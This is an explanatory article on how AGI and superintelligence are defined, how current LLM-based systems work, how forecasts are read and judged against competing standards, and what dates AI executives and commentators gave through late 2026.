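# Whether AGI and superintelligence are realistic near-term milestones, and the case for doubting current architectures

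## What are AGI and superintelligence, and what is a "current architecture"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Both terms describe what a system can do, however it is built. A pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it is neither.

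AI companies, forecasters and researchers disagree about when AGI and superintelligence will arrive. Some expect AGI within a year or two, while others doubt that today's technology can lead there at all. That technology is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In September 2026, OpenAI described AGI as possibly here or imminent with the release of its Astra model. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* compares that claim with older meanings of the term.

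### Where the terms come from

Superintelligence is the older idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far ahead of even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats this passage as the origin of what later writers called the singularity. Forecasters now speak of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors, and much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about how fast this would happen.

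*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence in its usual modern sense, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and an individual outperforms them at many tasks. Bostrom noted, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

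The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races by University of Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud. He used the phrase for machines that could do essentially any job in industry or war that otherwise requires a human mind. They had to rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, and to acquire and reason with general knowledge, but they didn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud also saw that the gap between AGI and superintelligence might be small. Even a machine that only equalled a person would never tire and would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years.

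The phrase spread separately through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion. He had reservations about the word "general", since every real system handles some kinds of problem better than others.

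Generality and level of ability are separate, though people now tend to conflate them in everyday use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who talk about AGI mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. He said the first LLMs were already general but not very capable. Forecasters set different thresholds for both generality and ability, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster specifies the threshold.

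### How a present-day system works

Most LLMs are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The transformer passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their relevance. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

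In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast body of text and adjust its parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. To do this, they lower the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one of the field's founding discoveries was that models trained this way improve reliably as they get larger and train on more data.

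People have long disagreed about whether predicting text can teach a model about more than text. Agüera y Arcas argues that good prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Humans are a poor comparison because brain damage can take away a person's language and leave their mathematics or chess intact, whereas LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

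A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At first, the scores came from human preferences. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces this step to OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method reached the public through ChatGPT in November 2022. From 2024, developers put much more weight on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed that such training could teach reasoning. The models began to work in written steps, revisit mistakes and verify their results.

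Reasoning of this kind takes computation while the model is running, which researchers call test-time compute. A model can write a few words of reasoning for an easy question and many pages for a hard one. Giving the model tools turns it into an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent why the totals in a sales spreadsheet are wrong. The model writes out its reasoning about likely causes, then writes a command to open the file. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text the model is predicting from. The model then writes a short program to recompute the sums, the software runs it, and the output shows that one column holds text instead of numbers. The model writes a correction, repeats the check and reports back.

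Every step in that job is next-token prediction. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so anything it infers about this company's spreadsheets carries over to the next job only if the surrounding software saves it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. Todd judged that all four were still working in October 2026. However, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that developers were increasingly seeking gains from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

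### Model architecture and hardware architecture

"Architecture" means two things in this debate. Model architecture is the design of the neural network, today usually a transformer. Hardware architecture is the design of the machine that runs the network, today digital chips that keep memory and processing largely apart. Bostrom used the word both ways in 1998, for a "highly parallel architecture" of processors and for the starting structure of an artificial brain. He treated the two as separate problems.

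Bostrom estimated the hardware needed to match the brain from its number of neurons and the rate at which they signal. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 5 × 10³ synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second at perhaps 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If processor speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

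None of this settled the question of software. Bostrom thought a brain-like machine would need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and rich sensory input. He wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust each parameter, suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly. That doubt has not held up, since developers train today's LLMs with backpropagation, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* lists one of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Other doubts about a method's limits may hold up better, but they need evidence from large systems as well as small ones.

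Sceptics today usually object to either the model or the hardware, and the two objections need different replies. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects to the model, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet and should learn better than people do from far less text. A defender can reply with test results, or propose a different network or training method on the same chips. An objection to the hardware might be that moving data between memory and processor takes too much time or energy for any model to reach AGI at a practical scale. Answering that requires calculations of speed, memory and power rather than high test scores, and a new network design helps only if it needs less of these.

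Many complaints about "current architectures" are about how models are trained. The transformer of 2026 is recognisably the design of 2017, but reinforcement learning and test-time compute have changed what developers can get it to do. An argument against a program that only continues internet text may therefore not apply to the systems now in use.

### How to read a forecast

A careful AGI forecast spreads probability over many dates, and the single year in a headline summarizes that spread. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines two common summaries. The mode, or modal year, is the year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that it will have arrived.

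The most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode) can be years away from the year by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived (the median). Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving that year, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later decades and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 26% at the end of that year, so the forecaster still thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by then. The total reaches 40% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% late in 2029, which is the median. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because arrival can't come earlier than today but can be delayed indefinitely.

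The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. A note they added that November explains that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028, and that of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031. When the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared its median-based output with the old mode and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's median had indeed moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026, but about a year of the apparent delay came from comparing two different statistics. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland also allowed that one could debate whether the scenario's timing represented a median or a mode.

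Other forecasts give the chance of arrival by a set date. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Halstead's median is therefore before 2030, with a 20% chance that an Automated Coder arrives after 2034 or never. The group's mathematical model had given 70% and nearly 90%, but Halstead thought that was overconfident and lowered both figures.

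Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. The same update states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) again assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Under that assumption, it gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Someone who expects a slowdown could accept all of its reasoning and still predict a later date.

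### What is in dispute in late 2026

The strongest systems now work as agents on long tasks, above all in software. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* tracks a series of agent tests on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% in October 2024 and Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in July 2026. AI has also proved long-open results in mathematics. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, suggest that Opus 5 matches human experts at picking promising lines of research, at least on tasks with verifiable answers. Performance remains uneven. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report in February 2026 still listed counting objects and reasoning about physical space among the simple things that general-purpose models got wrong. Goertzel, an expert user, told Musser that his impression of Astra was that it lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do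 himself. His criticism concerns originality more than usefulness.

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what counts, when it will come, and by what route.

Writers disagree about which systems count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Bach denies that even the systems of 2026 qualify. Writers also differ on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for TED-AI and forecasts superintelligence as a later milestone, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calls the group's TED-AI forecast a forecast of superintelligence.

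The disagreement about timing is partly factual. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. Their largest single piece of evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli replies that this evidence bears only on the automation of AI research. Mastering every other field after that may require data that AI developers do not have and cannot quickly collect, and METR's report gives someone who expects progress to stall at that point no reason to think otherwise.

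That exchange is already about how to reach AGI. Developers might get there by enlarging and retraining transformers or by adding abilities such as lasting memory, or they might have to replace the network or the chips. Good's loop adds the possibility that LLMs never become AGI themselves but grow good enough at AI research to design the system that does. A proof that transformers have some permanent limit would rule out LLMs becoming AGI themselves, but it would rule out this indirect route only if the limit also prevented them from designing a successor.

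## By what standards would AGI or superintelligence be judged to have arrived?

There is no generally accepted test for AGI. Some definitions compare AI with people at paid work. Others rely on exams, on how quickly a system learns, or on whether an AI company would choose it over human researchers. A system can be AGI by one definition and fall well short by another, as the argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026.

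### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Willison (2026) found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The definition is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wages employers pay. The humans could be typical workers or the best in their field, and it is unclear whether physical jobs such as plumbing count. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a more basic objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold for intelligence changes with the labour market. For example, if AI made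 translation almost free, translation would make up less of the economy's valuable work, although the AI's ability had not changed.

Surveys need tighter wording so that respondents all answer the same question. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about two milestones, defined in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. They put full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence, even though occupations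 consist of tasks and the two milestones should therefore arrive at about the same time, so their dates for either one depend heavily on the wording.

The most exact of the work-based definitions comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

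- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Professionals who work with AI get better at their jobs, so the standard would rise if the comparison were not fixed at 2025. LEAP's cost condition is looser than AI Impacts' requirement that machines be cheaper. Suppose a task takes a professional eight hours at $60 an hour, or $480. An AI that does it equally well for $2,000 is within LEAP's limit of $2,400 but too expensive to meet AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence.

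LEAP's definition is also demanding because it covers "every" occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was only average at teaching would not meet it, though it might well satisfy OpenAI's charter. The forecasts also depend on human judgement, because the panelists are predicting when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same publication instead describes the milestone as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version sets a higher human standard but does not require success in every occupation.

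### Tests of ability

Surveying whole occupations is slow and expensive, so other definitions use tests that a researcher could run in days. Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus are among the most widely cited. The easier one is about a "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges talk by text with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which;
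- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

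The harder question drops the word "weakly" and has different conditions. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio. It must average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and score at least 75% in each subject. It must solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Given a suitable robot body, it must also be able to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

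Conditions like these are easy to check, but they become outdated. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, and by 2025 leading models were averaging around 90% on MMLU without anyone concluding that they matched human experts in 57 fields. The Ferrari condition, by contrast, is too strict, because it would exclude a program that could do all the world's office work but could not control a robot's hands. Most people now forecasting AGI would count such a program.

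*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold for AGI with a grid that classifies systems by performance and by generality (narrow or general).

| Level | Performance | Narrow example (2023) | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
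| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It counts if it can do the work, even if it isn't on the market, whereas LEAP requires commercial availability. With the grid, people can agree that ChatGPT was general but not very good, the distinction Agüera y Arcas drew for the first LLMs. But the paper supplies no agreed set of tasks, so two people can place the same model on different levels.

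*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' main model of human cognitive skills. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

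The scores for each domain are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both it and GPT-4 scored zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Developers can partly hide the problem by giving a model a very long input or letting it search its own notes, but the paper treats these as workarounds rather than memory. The paper also acknowledges that a high total can hide a disabling gap, as in a system that scores 90% overall but, like a person with amnesia, can't form new long-term memories.

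A more general objection is that a list of human abilities may be the wrong way to measure a machine. The psychologists' theory describes how abilities vary together among people. Someone who is excellent at mathematics, for example, can usually also remember what happened last week. AI abilities don't vary together in this way, so an exam that predicts how well a person will do a job may predict much less about how well a model will do it.

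### Learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle tests, rejects lists of skills altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy skill at any particular task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's contribution from each task is

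D / (P + E)

where D is how far the task differs from what the system has met before, P is the relevant knowledge built into the system at the start, and E is the relevant experience it has had since. Its intelligence is a weighted average of this ratio over all the tasks in question. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, although they play equally well.

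Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest program that would do a given job, which no one can calculate exactly. The ARC tests are a practical substitute. They present unfamiliar problems that require very little prior knowledge, so memorizing many facts helps little. Chollet also offers an informal test, under which AGI has arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

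Bach's complaint that LLMs must read the whole internet, like Chollet's definition of intelligence, concerns how efficiently a system learns. For an employer, though, it hardly matters how much an AI read before it could do the accounts. A system might automate most office work after enormous training and still be unintelligent in Chollet's sense, but that would not make it less of a threat to jobs. Learning efficiency matters more when the work keeps changing or when few examples exist.

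### Replacing AI researchers

The AI Futures Project defines its two research milestones by whether an AI company would sooner give up humans or AI. The Automated Coder (AC) milestone is reached when the company would give up its human software engineers before its AI coding tools. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached when the company would give up a team of the world's best human researchers before its AI researchers.

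A choice like this accounts for AI's uneven abilities because the company weighs strengths and weaknesses together. It may prefer an AI researcher that makes silly mistakes but runs a thousand experiments overnight to a careful human team. But the choice is hypothetical for most companies, and only their own staff know enough to say how they would choose. Outside observers have to infer the answer from indirect evidence, such as how much AI speeds up the company's research.

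Neither milestone requires generality, so an SAR could be hopeless at law or nursing. Forecasters care about an SAR because it could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. The project's broader milestone, TED-AI, has to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, but Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. These are different thresholds, since a company can automate its payroll department with AI that is as good as an ordinary payroll clerk. If white-collar work required only ordinary professional competence, AI could automate all of it while the best mathematicians and novelists still outperformed it.

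### From AGI to superintelligence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains but gives no indication of how much. The AI Futures Project puts a number on it. Its forecasting model defines ASI as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. If m is the median professional's ability at some task and b is the best human's, superintelligence at that task starts at

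b + 2(b − m)

Chess has a rating scale to which the formula can be applied. Suppose the median professional is rated 2,500 and the world's best player 2,850. A superintelligent player would need to exceed the best player's rating by twice that 350-point gap, which means a rating of about 3,550, roughly where the best chess programs now stand. Few other fields have such a scale. Nobody can say what it would mean to be ahead of the best historian by twice the distance between that historian and a typical one, so for most work the formula is a rough guide to the size of gap the forecasters have in mind.

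The same system can count as superintelligence under one definition and only as AGI under another. In the DeepMind grid, a general system slightly better than every human would be at the top level, which Morris and colleagues equate with superintelligence. The AI Futures Project would call that system TED-AI, which is what it means by "AGI", and would reserve "ASI" for something well beyond it. Bostrom's definition would also exclude the system, because of the word "much". Whether a forecast of TED-AI is also a forecast of superintelligence, as Tadepalli treats it, therefore depends partly on the definition used.

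### AGI in a contract

For several years a large amount of money depended on what "AGI" meant. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and under the arrangement Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. The charter's definition was far too loose to determine when that had happened. Willison recounts a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

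That test is precise, but it measures commercial success rather than ability. A popular chatbot of modest ability could pass it, and a superhuman system would fail it if OpenAI kept the system in the laboratory or gave it away.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Until AGI, Microsoft had the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. An early declaration would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, which explains why they wanted outside judges. The announcement included no criteria for the panel to apply.

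The test lasted about six months. OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement on 27 April, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but not an exclusive one. The text does not mention the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, agreed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract, so the current agreement has no standard for AGI.

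### The claims of September 2026

At a press briefing for the launch of Astra on 3 September, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked if OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Information Age also quotes his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

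*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, though Brockman said that he himself thought "we're there". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. Siegler notes that Altman, like Brockman, was already presenting the launch as a moment that people might recognize in hindsight.

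Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in a post on 6 September, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." The post, reproduced in Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that another 400,000 GPUs were coming online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition or test result that would let readers check his claim.

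Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on LLMs alone, responded on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, and was pleased that it appeared to build explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, which he had been urging for nearly a decade. But he denied that success on the ARC-AGI tests proved AGI, and he expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He wanted to see it tried on the ten tasks in a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. The tasks include following the plot of an unseen film and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus described his reaction as very tentative because OpenAI had revealed little about how the system worked.

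Other researchers objected to the inference from test scores. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He added that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general. Johnson went further and argued that nobody could justify the claim on public evidence, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to judge it by. By the same reasoning, a confident denial could not be justified either.

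### Four verdicts on one model

Astra's grade depends on which standard one applies.

| Standard | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | ChatGPT was already "Emerging AGI" in 2023 | AGI, at level 1 or higher |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model | Strong, but disputed |
| LEAP's definition | On sale, but with no published comparison across every occupation | Not shown |
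| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues still expected it in the future in November 2026 | No |

The DeepMind grid is the easiest standard to meet. Astra is far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, so it is at least an Emerging AGI. Rating it higher would require evidence that it matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks. Brockman's claim is easy to defend by this standard, but so is the claim that AGI arrived years before Astra.

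Chollet's standard gives a split result for Astra. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, used its own harness, and 99.9% when it used one from OpenAI. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test, much like the scaffolding around an agent. The complaint in Constantin's title is fair for someone studying the neural network, but a customer buys the model and its software together and may not care which of them produced the score. Neither score accounts for the amount of training behind Astra, which is in the denominator of Chollet's ratio. The foundation called Astra meaningful progress towards generalization but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

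Astra meets LEAP's requirement of commercial availability, since OpenAI offers it to paying users and developers. It is harder to show that Astra outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. The trivial failures Walsh describes would not settle this, because the definition lets a system fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each job, although they would count heavily under Chollet's informal test. Goertzel finds that Astra does what he could do himself, only faster, which is what one would expect of a very useful assistant that has not yet overtaken the best people in a field. But this is one expert's impression, and a fair grader would leave the result open until someone had surveyed the occupations.

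The research standard had not been met in November, according to graders who were among the most bullish forecasters. One version of the model that Lifland and colleagues used was adjusted to fit METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It put AI's research taste in September 2026, meaning its ability to choose promising experiments, at about the level of a median researcher. That level is valuable when thousands of copies can work at once, but it falls short of what the SAR milestone requires.

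Someone could accept every verdict in the table without contradiction and correctly say either that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't, depending on the standard. The last two rows matter more for whether AI will soon replace most professionals or take over AI research, and Astra had not met either standard.

### Is the term worth keeping?

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that a term this flexible does more harm than good. They say AGI has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology that is about to exist. They write that definitions vary mostly in ways that suit the finances of the companies trying to build it or the beliefs of its enthusiasts. Their examples include OpenAI's charter, the $100 billion profit test, and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he had no concise definition. In their view, the term is used to inspire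 awe, as "AI" was before marketers overused it.

Hanna and Bender argue that the term "AGI" makes a program that predicts text sound like a solution to unrelated social problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has suggested that people need not worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also argue that the promise of an age of abundance makes regulation and spending on present needs seem less urgent. They link promises of AGI to the Stargate data-centre programme and to a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

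The history of the OpenAI contract, in which two companies redefined AGI to fit a financial arrangement, supports their point about interests, as does Huang's post. Their claim that the term is empty is weaker, because LEAP's definition, at least, is demanding and specific. They also assume that an LLM is proficient only at predicting words. Agüera y Arcas would reply that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. Showing that executives exaggerate does not resolve this factual dispute.

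Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general" for a different reason. He has long argued that human intelligence is highly specialized, and that people seem general to themselves only because they never think of the problems they cannot solve. On this view, matching humans would not make a machine general. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that no finite system is best at everything, but a brain can in principle learn an enormous range of things, and people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun is right that the human level is not a natural endpoint. But the human range is still the useful comparison for judging AI's effects on work or security, because the machines would be taking over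 work that people do.

There is also a historical case for keeping the term. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for a "nutcase". "AGI" gave that small community a name for its goal while most of the field built narrow systems. The term is still useful because there is still a real distinction between a chess program and a machine that can turn to almost anything. The definition has also moved in both directions. Musser observes that researchers used to move the threshold after each success, such as at chess or Go, so that machines still fell short, whereas AI companies now try to eliminate it.

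In forecasting, "AGI" is useful mainly as a label for a family of milestones, so a predicted date for it needs one of the definitions above. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR and TED-AI separately for this reason. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to share revenue until a panel verified AGI, but later chose 2030 as the end date instead.

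## What dates have AI companies and commentators given?

Most heads of leading AI companies expect AGI, or something close to it, by about 2030, and a few say it is already here. Well-known commentators give a wider range of dates. Hardly any two of these people are predicting the same milestone. The table gives a recent dated statement from each.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026 |
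| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI by 2030 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | AGI has arrived |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | AI able to do most white-collar tasks by August 2027 |
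| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | High risk of an AI takeover by late 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | Even odds of full automation by 2040 |

### OpenAI

Altman's dates have moved earlier over two years. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days would put it between 2030 and 2032. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) gave 2030 as his date for AI that surpasses any human in any specialty. A long interview with him came out on 26 August 2026, and according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), he now put AGI at the end of that year.

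His remarks about the singularity are harder to use. In July 2026 he claimed it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). On a podcast released on 6 December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) that the term has no agreed threshold or set date, which may explain why Altman could make both claims.

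Brockman gave a percentage instead of a year. Testifying in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he put progress towards AGI at 80% (*Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, 2026). He said the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". This percentage can't be turned into a date without knowing what it measures, and the last fifth of a project can take longer than everything before it. By September Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI, so either the remaining 20% took four months or he was applying a looser standard.

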